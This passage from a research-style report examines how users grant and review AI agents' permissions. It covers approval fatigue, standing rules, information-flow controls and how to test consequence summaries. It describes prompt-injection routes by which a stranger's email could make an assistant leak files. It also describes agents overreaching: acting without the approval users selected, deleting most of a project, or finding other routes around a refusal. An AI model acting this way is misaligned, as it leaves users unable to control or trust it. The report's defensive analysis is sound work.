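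Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was small. Only 16 of the 35 people in that group came from the original random assignment. In the original sample, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than case-by-case approval (interval 9.8 to 40.2), so the later recruits did not create the result. A more serious limit is that the day was scripted and lasted about 11 minutes, with nobody's own money or messages at stake. The designs also differed in several ways at once, so the study can't show that writing rules makes people approve more.

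For the household assistant, a "never" rule for sending mail would remove the four data-theft routes that use email. An "ask" rule would not change what the assistant's permissions allow in combination, but each of those routes would require the user's approval.

Yan's four categories, like a switch for each permission, also can't be used to let the assistant read files and send mail but not send the files.

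### The access that takes effect

Commercial products offer similar rules, but the software may not do what the user chose. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents by granting each one access where they could, giving it tasks under different settings, then trying to take the access away. They also summarise Zhang and Wang's (2026) review of 18 commercial web agents, which found the same gap between the authorisations users select and the broader ones that take effect.

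Several examples come from ordinary use, with no attacker involved:

| What the user sees or selects | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude: "Needs approval" for creating email drafts | Claude sometimes created a draft without asking |
| Claude Cowork: access to a folder, with a warning implying that it ends with the task | The old task kept the access and could use it again when reopened |
| ChatGPT: approval before each action in a connected app | In agent mode, the remote browser could open Gmail without asking |

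In the first case, the tool call that Claude logged in the browser was tagged as requiring no approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic about it on 2 July. Creating the draft without a further prompt was arguably sensible, since the user had asked for it, but the user had no way to insist on being asked because the other two settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked". An accurate consequence summary has to describe what the software enforces, because one based on the user's settings would have told the user to expect a prompt that did not always appear.

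OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, made automatic review more visible to users. It had a switch for turning the feature on, which was off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in a session at once.

ChatGPT's settings have changed since the walkthroughs, when Michael and Roesner found no way to approve actions in advance in its ordinary chat mode. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, a current help page, lists up to four levels: "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions". Users can set a default and choose a different level for an app, or for one of two accounts connected to the same app. They can also change the level from an approval prompt. If they choose "Allow low-risk actions" there, ChatGPT carries out the current action and stops asking about later low-risk ones with that account.

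A household assistant that can read mail already has two of the three features in Willison's test, even though "Allow read actions" probably sounds like the careful choice. With this setting, ChatGPT would still ask before making changes, so the user would have to spot any problem then.

Taking access away is also harder than granting it. According to OpenAI, changing an app's permission does not disconnect the app or withdraw the access that the user granted at the provider. Switching from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask" changes when ChatGPT asks, but Google or another provider still lists the same access. To end that access, the user has to disconnect the account, and the provider may have its own control for unlinking it. Michael and Roesner found no way to permanently withdraw folder access in Claude Cowork other than uninstalling the app or using the computer's own controls. Zhang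 and Wang also reported missing or deceptive options for withdrawing access.

Academic designs are no better in this respect. Only six of the 21 proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed clearly let users change or revoke a permission after setting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Five of the 21 predict suitable rules from the request and its context instead of asking the user to set any permissions.

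None of these products appears to show users what their permissions allow in combination. Michael and Roesner don't describe a screen that does this in any of the five agents they tested. OpenAI's instructions cover permissions by app and by account, but don't describe a view of what several connected apps allow together. Another product may have one, but a household user of a leading assistant would have to open the settings for mail, files and browsing separately and work out the combined effect.

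### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, had earlier quoted Anthropic's figure as 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people stop "paying close attention to what they're approving".

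A high approval rate does not by itself prove that people approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and someone who checked every prompt carefully would approve those too. To distinguish careful checking from habit, a researcher has to include commands known to be dangerous and count how many people refuse them.

Anthropic ran such a test. Hyrax reported that people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic reviewer blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping, and it was testing its own product. Still, the gap is very large, and the fall in people's rate within a session is consistent with fatigue.

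If people catch 17% of dangerous actions when fresh and 5% when tired, a prompt late in the session must be 3.4 times as likely to concern a real danger to prevent as much harm. Each unnecessary prompt therefore makes later ones less useful. The volunteers who tested the Ledger's approval screen made only 12 decisions each, so they were still fairly fresh. Nobody has tested whether a consequence summary still helps at the fiftieth prompt.

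Hyrax also cited Anthropic data showing that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. This suggests that users read a plan more closely than a prompt, though it doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because people often reject a plan when they want the work done differently. A plan covers a whole task in one decision, so it is a promising place to summarize what the steps do together.

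Since August, automatic review has been the default for Claude Code users on several personal and team plans. It removes the repeated prompts, but users then learn even less about what the agent can do, because they no longer see most individual requests.

In Yan's study, much depended on what happened after the reviewing model flagged an action. The model flagged all seven overreach actions, but it could only pass them to a person, and people approved almost half. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach but also three of the 11 required actions, including the airport ride.

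### Prompts that hide the effect

People also approve harmful actions for reasons other than fatigue. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents damaged or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. The way users reviewed the agent's requests contributed to 105 of these reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. Some reports fell into both groups.

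One prompt in the reports asked the user to approve the command "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file, so even a user who read the prompt closely would be approving code they hadn't seen.

People who post about an agent deleting their files are not a random sample of users, so these counts don't measure how often such damage happens. The posts do show that stricter rules can backfire. One user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

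Zhong and colleagues propose asking users to approve the result of an agent's work instead of each command. Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes to files in a separate area. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and decides whether to keep the changes. The system still asks before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the system held the changes from the other three for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

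The final review gives the user an accurate account of the combined effect of the agent's actions on their files, based on what happened rather than on the agent's description. However, it covers only that session and doesn't show what else the agent could have done. It also works only for actions that can wait. An assistant could save its replies to the school as drafts for the user to review together in the evening, but if it has already emailed a plumber, the plumber may be on the way before the user reviews the email.

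### Predicting the user's answer

Software can also reduce prompts by learning how the user would answer them. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for travel, banking, health and other purposes. They could share always, share once, refuse once or refuse always. In five questions, the assistant also requested data the task did not need.

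The researchers then built a model to predict these decisions. It combines a language model, which uses the person's earlier answers, with a method that finds people who answered similarly. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time, or 94.4% when only high-confidence predictions were counted. With no earlier answers from the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and answers from one to four earlier requests improved this by 10.8%. At 85.1% accuracy, an assistant that made 20 such decisions a day would get about three wrong.

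Accuracy here means agreement with the person's own answers, and people often shared too much. Only 3.0% of participants never shared data that a task didn't need. When participants wrongly believed that such data was necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat these mistakes, and the user would have fewer chances to notice them.

Fatigue makes this worse. *Let the Agent Do It?*, an interview and survey study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may be tired of being asked. If someone approves 97% of prompts, a model can learn little from their decisions except to approve. The practitioners' experiences also suggest that a refusal can mean either "not this action" or "not this whole approach". A model that can't tell the difference may keep looking for other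 ways to do what the user meant to forbid.

Prediction also doesn't explain what permissions allow in combination. Wu and colleagues predict whether a user would share a particular piece of data for a particular request. A user could accept each of those decisions and still object to what a tool learned from all of them. Standing rules at least give the user a list to read, whereas a prediction model's rules are implicit in past answers, so the product would have to work out what they allow and show it separately.

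### Comparing ways to involve the user

These designs are hard to compare because each study uses its own tasks. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform that tests different designs on the same tasks. They tried six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three programs simulating users who respond in different ways. No design was best in every scenario. They found that user input can greatly improve privacy and security, that AI help can reduce users' mental effort, and that designers have to allow for fatigue.

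Software can't take over completely. In one of their examples, an email asks the assistant for details of a family reunion, and perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a cousin or a stranger. A good design would save the user's attention for questions like this.

According to Yan, one of the platform's assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule, and the simulations showed that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. For instance, permission to send details of a family reunion to one cousin should not become permission to send them to anyone who claims to be family.

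The simulated users make it easy to try many designs, but they can't show what a real person would understand about an agent's permissions. The platform could test whether a design still works if people approve more requests as they tire. Testing whether a summary slows that rise in approvals would require human participants.

### Choosing when to ask

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of prompts as a mathematical problem. If an agent asks after every step, the user might as well do the job, but if it asks only at the end, one early mistake can ruin everything that follows. In an eight-step shopping task where each step has an 87.5% chance of being right, the chance of having made no mistakes is about 59% after four steps and about 34% after all eight (0.875⁸).

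For each possible time of the next check, their method estimates how long the user would need to get the whole task done correctly:

expected time = time to check + P(no mistake) × time for the rest + Σ P(first mistake at step m) × (time to find and correct it + time to redo the work + time for the rest)

The sum covers every step since the last check. The software works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

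The researchers tested this on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents doing shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with scheduled checks, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred the scheduled checks. Scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when the agent's mistake came early, but took about 4.5% longer when it came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, so scheduled checks would save less time with a more reliable agent.

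The model counts only time, so an email to the wrong person counts the same as a wrong item in a shopping basket if both take equally long to fix. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money, distress and risk to the calculation, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions however reliable the agent is. The required check is especially important for prompt injection, because the model schedules fewer checks as an agent becomes more accurate, but an agent that rarely makes mistakes of its own may still follow a stranger's instructions.

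Checking several steps together gives the user a better view of their combined effect than prompting for each one. It also takes less effort than reviewing everything at the end, and participants spent 38% less time on each check. But they saved that time partly because the model treats everything before the last check as correct, so they looked only at the newest steps. In the invoice case, one check might cover creating report.csv and the next sending it. The user could easily approve both unless the second check also showed what went into the file, as the Ledger's screen does.

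## Granting access by choosing the thing itself

Prompts, standing rules and automatic review are all ways to control an assistant that has access to far more than any one task needs. Another approach is to reduce that access until there is little left to explain. If the household assistant could open only one folder and send messages only to the school, the user could see what might go wrong without much help. Narrow permissions can mean that the user is asked for approval more often, though, unless the software treats something the user already does, such as picking a file, as granting permission.

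### Designation and admonition

The computer scientist Ka-Ping Yee developed this idea in *User Interaction Design for Secure Systems* (2002) and *Aligning Security and Usability* (2004). Yee compares two ways of limiting a program's access. In security by admonition, the program has broad access, and the system warns the user or asks for confirmation when the program tries something doubtful. In security by designation, the program starts with almost no access and gains more only when the user selects something for it to use. Email attachments already work this way, since attaching a file also gives the recipient permission to read it.

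An agent's approval prompts are what Yee calls security by admonition, in which the system interrupts the user to warn or ask. Yee objects that the system has to decide when to ask without information about what the user would accept. The more a program can do beyond what the user wants, the less accurate those decisions are. A user who picks a file also knows why the program needs it, whereas a prompt comes from the program and may not make the reason for the request clear.

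On the desktop computers of 2004, a program could open any of the user's files. When the user picked one in the "Open" window, the program received only its name and then used its own broad access to open it, much as Hardy's compiler did. Yee proposed changing what happens behind the window:

1. The program asks the operating system to show the window.
2. The user picks a file, such as the insurance policy.
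3. The operating system gives the program a file handle, which is a capability for that one file.
4. The program opens the policy and has no way to open the user's other files.

The user sees the same window and makes the same click as before. Yee also suggested a "mail handle", which would let a program email only the address the user picks from the address book, so a virus could not email itself to anyone else.

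File picking is one application of ten broader guidelines:

| Guideline | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Path of least resistance | The most natural way to do a task is also the safest |
| Appropriate boundaries | The software separates things where the difference matters to the user |
| Explicit authorization | A program gains access only through an action that people understand as granting it |
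| Visibility | The user can easily check which programs have access to what |
| Revocability | The user can easily take access back, where that is possible |
| Expected ability | The user never seems to have a power that they lack |
| Trusted path | Nobody can fake or tamper with the channel through which the user grants access |
| Identifiability | Identical things look identical, and different things look different |
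| Expressiveness | The user can state the limits they want |
| Clarity | The effect of a grant is plain before the user makes it |

A file picker does well on most of these guidelines but doesn't list the access each program already has. CapDesk, an experimental desktop built on designation, largely met every guideline except visibility and revocability. Polaris applied the same idea to ordinary Windows programs, and 20 of the 24 people who tried it found it comfortable enough for daily work. This result is encouraging about convenience but doesn't measure safety.

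Picking single items isn't always practical. A disk search tool needs access to the whole disk, so Yee suggests the user could grant it by installing the tool in a special folder. Designation fails with phishing, because a click on an email link doesn't show whether the person wanted the real PayPal site or a lookalike. Yee falls back on warnings in that case, preferably ones that inform people without interrupting them.

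### Buttons that carry a permission

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues extended file picking to cameras, location, text messages and data in other apps. Their system supplies buttons that an app can place on its own screen. When the user presses the camera button, the system takes one photo and hands it to the app, which never controls the camera. The app can't draw over the button or press it. The button works only after it has been fully visible for 200 milliseconds, so an app can't make it appear under a finger that is already moving to tap.

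Some tasks need two permissions at once, such as camera and location for a photo tagged with a place. The researchers allowed a single button to grant both, but only for combinations on a list they fixed in advance. Otherwise, an app that needed only the camera could have offered one button that granted every permission.

To see how many apps could work this way, the researchers went through the menus of 100 popular Android apps. Ninety-one needed access only in direct response to something the user did. The researchers concluded that only five would need permanent access if the system also allowed scheduled access, such as a backup every 12 hours, and a few other changes were made. They also reviewed known browser flaws that affected users' devices and data, and judged that their design would prevent 36 of 44 in Chrome and 25 of 26 in Firefox. They based this on the flaw reports and did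 not test the design against attackers.

The design also fits what many people already believe. In a survey of 139 people, more than 40% wrongly thought that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something. In a second survey, most of the 186 people shown screenshots of Android apps thought that an app couldn't, and shouldn't be able to, use the camera or send a text until they pressed the relevant button. But Android gave apps permanent access when the user installed them. Software that works the way people assume needs less explaining, which is a large part of the case for designation.

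Roesner and colleagues did not try to control what an app does with data after receiving it. Every app in their system could use the internet, so an app that received one photo could send it anywhere.

### A smaller household assistant

People mostly type requests to an agent and let it find what it needs, so there may be no click that grants permission. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that the task itself can grant permission, much as dragging a file onto an upload button allows only that upload. The paper acknowledges the common objection that everyday language is too ambiguous to define a precise permission. The objection has some merit, because "send the school the form" could match three different forms. A picker that opens at that point would let the user choose the right form with one click.

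A click is also harder to forge than written permission. Iyer and Babu, who hide risky tools until a trusted source authorises their use, found that this protection fails if text in an email can count as the authorisation.

Suppose the household user sets up the assistant again to deal with a school trip. The user picks one folder, called "School", and the school's address as the only recipient. The assistant does its web reading in a separate session, which has no access to mail or files and uses a browser that isn't signed in to anything. A theft still needs a private source, an entry for a stranger's instructions and an exit, so the routes multiply as before:

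| Setup | Private sources | Entries | Exits | Routes | Routes that reach a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original permissions | Mail, files | Mail, web | Sent mail, web | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 8 |
| One folder | Mail, folder | Mail, web | Sent mail, web | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 8 |
| One folder and one recipient | Mail, folder | Mail, web | Mail to the school, web | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 4 |
| Separate sessions: mail | Mail, folder | Mail | Mail to the school | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | 0 |
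| Separate sessions: web | None | Web | Web | 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 | 0 |

Picking a folder and a recipient limits the damage, though it doesn't reduce the number of routes. A thief who gets into the folder finds a trip form instead of a passport scan, and half the routes now end at the school. Separating the sessions removes most of the routes. It also keeps the assistant out of the user's shop account, because the session that can request a password reset can't read the email with the link. A stranger's email could still make the assistant forward the school a letter from the user's doctor, which would be embarrassing, but the stranger wouldn't receive the letter.

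The separation works only if nothing passes between the sessions. If the user pastes a paragraph from a website into the mail session, the web becomes an entry there too, and the number of routes there rises from two to four. If both sessions share the assistant's memory, the assistant could also carry private data to the web.

The user also loses some convenience. To compare energy prices, the assistant needs the household's electricity usage, which is on a bill in the mail. The user now has to find that figure and type it in.

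### Data that loses rights as it moves

Some tasks need private data and the web together. ChainCaps, the system by Jiang and colleagues that limits where each piece of data may go, allows the mixture and restricts what comes out of it. Each piece of data starts with a budget, which is the set of destinations it may reach. When a tool *t* makes something new, *y*, from inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, the new budget is

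B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

where Pass(t) is the widest budget that the tool's description allows for its output. Suppose an agent uses a tool that allows both destinations below to summarise a salary spreadsheet together with public news:

| Data | Show to the user | Send over the web |
|---|---|---|
| Salary spreadsheet | Yes | No |
| Public news | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of both | Yes | No |

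The agent can show the summary to the user but can't send it out, however often it rewrites the text. Because budgets can only shrink, no chain of tools can open a destination to data if that destination was off limits to one of the data's sources. The only way around this is a one-time exception for a particular transfer.

The software can't detect which parts of what the model read it actually used, so it counts everything the model has read as an input. If the household assistant opened the doctor's letter while looking for the school's email, its reply to the school would inherit the letter's limits, and ChainCaps would block it. Jiang and colleagues reduce this problem by resetting the limits when a new task starts. In difficult but harmless cases, this cut needless blocks from 45% to 20%.

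Researchers tested ChainCaps with five models on 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks, and ran each task three times. ChainCaps reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from between 25% and 68%, depending on the model, to between 0% and 4.8%, and the agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. Many of the remaining failures involved scripts or commands that moved data in ways the software couldn't detect. The researchers chose tasks to stress the system, so the higher figures don't describe everyday use.

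Protection also depended heavily on the quality of the "manifests", the files that describe each tool and set the starting budgets:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

A household user can't write these files, so the app's maker would have to. ChainCaps can spare users a long explanation only if a specialist has already described the tools accurately.

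### Fewer prompts, with different questions

ChainCaps is a form of information-flow control, in which software labels data and checks the labels before an action. CaMeL and FIDES, two other designs of this kind, also hide untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The main change for users is that the agent needs to ask for permission less often.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals an agent would need for the tasks it completed from a standard set of office, banking and travel tasks. The agent ran on o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. When it asked before every consequential action, it needed about 48 approvals. With FIDES, which asks only when an action fails a check, it needed about 19 and completed a similar share of tasks.

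Rarer prompts may also be more informative. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command line for agents that tracks data in a similar way. In 39 of the 45 runs where an attack reached the model, the first approval request was for the attack itself.

Prudentia, the system that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted email instead of approving each action it leads to. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user would normally have to approve ten actions. With Prudentia, the user can endorse the email once, and the assistant then carries out all ten. One question is easier to consider carefully than ten, but a mistake can do more harm, because endorsing a malicious email lets a stranger direct the assistant. The user therefore needs to know that the assistant may act on anything in the email without asking again.

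Kolluri and colleagues assumed people would stop malicious actions and left the design of the prompts to future work. They offered no similar blanket approval for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the situation.

### Open-ended tasks and lost usefulness

Narrow access is hardest to arrange when nobody knows at the start what a task will need. "Sort out the boiler" might require the warranty, a plumber's address, the calendar and a payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an agent's plan determines which permissions it needs, and that software has to reassess them as the work changes. But asking the user about each new item brings back the repeated prompts. Under *AgentBound* (2025), for example, an agent that works in a different folder on every run needs new consent each time.

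Software can ask the user fewer questions by predicting what a task will need. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent that does this from the user's request and a list of the project's files, before it loads their contents. The prediction limits the agent's permissions for the whole task, and any helper agents must stay within that limit. A poor prediction could block useful work or allow too much, but an instruction hidden in a document can't raise the limit later.

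Another solution is to start with narrow permissions and widen them when necessary. In ConLeash, the system by Li and colleagues, when an agent tries to email a brochure, the user is prompted to choose both which files it may attach and who may receive them. Later requests within those limits go ahead without a prompt. On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had allowed. Fifteen of the 16 people in the study preferred it to the ordinary design.

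Strict limits make agents less useful. Kolluri and colleagues report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion by up to 30% in earlier tests. When nobody was available to approve actions, *Flowsh*'s completion rate on knowledge tasks was 35.3 percentage points lower than that of a lax setup. In one run, the agent took a meeting date from an email that the invitees weren't allowed to read. It asked the user to confirm the date and never sent the invitation.

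Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons are unfair because they assume that an agent without these checks never has to wait for approval. In practice, many agents ask before consequential actions. In tests with o3-mini where no approvals were available, an agent that had to ask every time completed only 24.3% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia. This is a good reply for a household assistant that would otherwise ask about every email, but it is less persuasive for users who would have let the assistant act without asking.

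### Small permissions that add up

Narrow permissions can also accumulate. Suppose the user gives the assistant 12 tasks over a year, each with its own folder and its own recipient, and never removes any access. The number of ways to send a folder to someone depends on how the software stores the permissions:

| How the software stores permissions | Folder and recipient pairs after 12 tasks |
|---|---|
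| Folders and recipients separately | 12 × 12 = 144 |
| Each folder together with its recipient | 12 |
| Each pair only until its task ends | 1 at a time |

In the first case, the user made 12 sensible choices and ended up allowing 132 pairs they never considered. Storing each folder with its recipient, as ConLeash's combined options do, prevents most of this. But an assistant could still copy text from one folder into an email to someone else, so the software also has to track where the data goes or start each task in a fresh session.

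People may also grant narrow permissions more freely. In the ConLeash study, participants gave lasting permissions with limits 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones in the ordinary design. Their total access may still have been smaller, but we can't tell from the count alone. Ending permissions automatically would help, since few people review old ones. But Michael and Roesner found two academic proposals that turn a user's answers into lasting rules and give the user no way to prevent or undo this.

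### What the user still needs to know

Even the smaller household assistant needs a short consequence summary. For the mail session, it might read:

> The assistant can send the school anything in your mail or your School folder. It can't write to anyone else or use the web. This access ends when the task is finished.

This summary describes one setup rather than giving a warning that would fit most assistants, and it makes an improvement obvious. If the user picked only the school's messages instead of the whole mailbox, the assistant would have almost nothing to leak.

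Choosing an item doesn't tell the user everything about the permission. A chosen folder may later contain new files, including files from other people. The user also needs to know whether the assistant can change the files or only read them, and which address the name "School" refers to. Sharma and Grossman designed their system to enforce limits on particular resources, but it doesn't set those limits.

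The user also needs to know what the assistant can do within its limits. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that hiding tools doesn't stop an agent from misusing a tool that the user has authorised, or from entering the wrong details. For example, an assistant that can write only to the school can still accept a place on a trip that the family can't afford.

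## How to test whether a summary works

Even the smaller household assistant needs a consequence summary, and its designers have to find out whether people who read one make better decisions. Counting clicks on "Allow" isn't enough, because someone who lets the assistant send the insurance policy to a stranger may have skipped the summary, misread it, or understood it and not minded. Designers would need a different remedy in each case.

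### Five outcomes

A study should measure five outcomes separately:

| Outcome | How to measure it | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Eye tracking, or a question about what the summary contained | Which file did it name? |
| Understanding each permission | Questions about one permission at a time | Can the assistant open old messages? |
| Inferring the combination | Questions that need two or more permissions | Can it email a file to a stranger? |
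| Deciding | Approvals, refusals and limits | Does the user let it send the file? |
| What the agent finally does | A record of its actions in a test account | Did the file leave? |

Noticing is the easiest thing to overlook when testing a summary. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it with eye tracking and brain scans, which few product teams could afford. They also cite a cheaper method from an earlier online experiment. Researchers changed the text after people had clicked through a rapid series of messages, and only 14% of people spotted the change immediately. A study of summaries could name an unexpected file in a late prompt and check whether people notice it.

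The order of the tasks affects the results. People should make their decisions before they answer any questions, because a question about emailing files to strangers would alert them to that risk. Questions about combinations should come before questions about single permissions, because the latter would remind people of the parts they need to connect.

A researcher can label an agent's request to take a particular action as unsafe or harmless in advance, but there is no request to label when a user is connecting tools. The researcher could instead give people a list of errands and one restriction, such as "no document may go to anyone but the school", and let them choose the permissions and limits. Software could then work out whether those settings still allow the forbidden outcome and which errands the agent can still do.

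The table needs its last row because approvals don't account for everything an agent does. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, about a tenth of the overreach that went ahead under standing rules ran automatically, so a count of approvals would have missed it. An agent may also find another way to do what the user refused.

### Questions about combined reach

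For the household assistant, the researcher could tell all participants three facts: the assistant's browser is not signed in to anything; the online shop resets passwords by email alone; and the bank, and the account that holds the user's mail and files, also require a code from the user's phone. Participants would then answer "yes", "no" or "don't know" to eight questions that begin "With these four permissions, could Household Assistant…"

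| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| …email your insurance policy to someone you have never met? | Yes | Read files, send mail |
| …delete your insurance policy from your online storage? | No | It can only read files |
| …get into your account at the online shop? | Yes | Browse, read mail |
| …get into your account at the bank? | No | The bank needs a code from your phone |
| …copy an account number from an old bill into a form on a website? | Yes | Read mail, browse |
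| …copy a photo stored only on your phone into a form on a website? | No | No permission covers the phone's photos |
| …send a stranger one of your files because the stranger's email told it to? | Yes | Read mail, read files, send mail |
| …send a text from your phone number because a stranger's email told it to? | No | No permission covers text messages |

Each true item has a false partner with similar wording, so people can't pick out the right answers by how alarming they sound. The false items catch people who think the assistant can do anything. This is a real risk, since about half of the people in the laboratory study by Felt and colleagues whose apps could not send text messages believed that they could. Someone who answers "yes" to everything gets all four true items right. To correct for this, the researcher can subtract the share of false items they accepted from the share of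 true ones:

score = 100% − 100% = 0

Some of these questions may test reading instead of reasoning. Suppose the summary is "Household Assistant can send anything in your mail or files to anyone, and a stranger's email could make it do so." This answers the first and seventh questions, but doesn't explain how the assistant could get into the shop account. The researcher should keep separate scores for the questions the summary answers and the ones it doesn't.

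The researcher should also report the scores on combinations separately for people who understood each permission involved.

### Why both approval rates are needed

A summary can reduce unsafe approvals by helping people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones, or just by making them warier. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Sensitivity (d′) is how well someone tells the two kinds of request apart. The criterion (c), a measure of bias, is how much evidence of a problem they need before they refuse, so a lower c means they refuse more readily.

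*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the theory to people checking AI-assisted work, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that people refuse, and F is the share of harmless requests they refuse. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

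With the conventional prompt in the Ledger study, people approved 55.0% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of harmless ones. They therefore refused 45.0% and 8.3%:

d′ = z(45.0%) − z(8.3%) = −0.126 − (−1.383) = 1.26

c = −½ × (−0.126 − 1.383) = 0.75

The same calculation for all four screens gives:

| Screen | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
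| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with the richer screens were better at telling harmless requests from unsafe ones and also more willing to refuse. A screen that only made people warier, perhaps by adding a red border to the conventional prompt, would leave sensitivity at 1.26. To bring unsafe approvals down to the Ledger's 24.2%, people using that screen would have to refuse about 29% of harmless requests, twice as many as with the Ledger. A researcher who reported only unsafe approvals would rate the two screens as equally good.

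These figures come from pooled counts, so they are only a rough guide to individuals. It is hard to calculate d′ for one person because each saw only six unsafe requests, and z is infinite for anyone who refused all six. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a common correction, which adds half a refusal to the count and one request to the total, so six out of six becomes 6.5 out of 7, or 92.9%.

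Longer explanations could affect either measure. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies AI models that check other models' work, raises two possibilities. A convincing account of many steps could lower sensitivity by making errors harder to catch. Alternatively, each extra step could give the checker something else to doubt, shifting its criterion towards refusal so that it rejects more correct work. Both possibilities are worth testing in people who read a detailed consequence summary.

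### The same facts without the summary

If one group sees a summary and the other sees a bare prompt, the summary group also has more information. The control group therefore needs the same facts in unsummarized form, such as the chronological log in the Ledger study.

Because the Ledger also highlighted the important events, a new study would need four groups to separate the effect of the summary from that of the highlights: the log alone, the log with highlights, the log with a summary, and the log with both. This design uses participants efficiently because data from every participant helps estimate both effects.

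When users connect tools, a test could show the control group one list of the four permissions, with the facts about passwords and phone codes as separate notes. The summary group would see the same list and notes, plus a sentence connecting them. A third group could see a general warning instead of that sentence, such as "Review this request carefully". If the warning worked just as well, the summary's content would not explain its benefit.

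### Deliberately wrong summaries

Hossain and colleagues call for a test with wrong or incomplete summaries, and the invoice case would suit it. One summary could include the false claim that report.csv contains only monthly totals, while the history beside it still shows the agent copying the raw rows. Another could leave out the rows but contain nothing false. A third could include a notice that part of the record is missing, to test whether people respond to a visible gap.

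The wrong summaries have to be rare. If a third of all the summaries were wrong, people would soon learn to distrust them all, and the results would hardly apply to a product that is usually right. One approach is to show each person a series of accurate summaries with one wrong one near the end. This provides only one useful decision per person, but about 100 people would be enough to estimate the share who approve the wrongly summarized request to within about 10 percentage points.

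The researcher should also record whether people open the evidence and how confident they are when they are wrong, because the redesigned display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested seemed to raise false confidence.

Tests should also check whether summaries describe harmless requests correctly. If a summary falsely says that a reply to the school contains the insurance policy, the user may refuse to send it. After a few such mistakes, they may start ignoring accurate summaries.

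### When violations are rare

Half of the requests in the Ledger study were unsafe. Suppose instead that an agent makes 1,000 requests and only 10 are unsafe. If people approved requests at the same rates as in the study, the results would be:

| | Conventional prompt | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved (of 10) | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Harmless requests refused (of 990) | About 82 | About 140 |

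The Ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions but cause about 58 more needless refusals, or about 19 for each unsafe action stopped. This could be worthwhile if the unsafe action leaks a passport and a needless refusal wastes ten seconds, but not if the leaks are trivial and each refusal leaves an errand undone.

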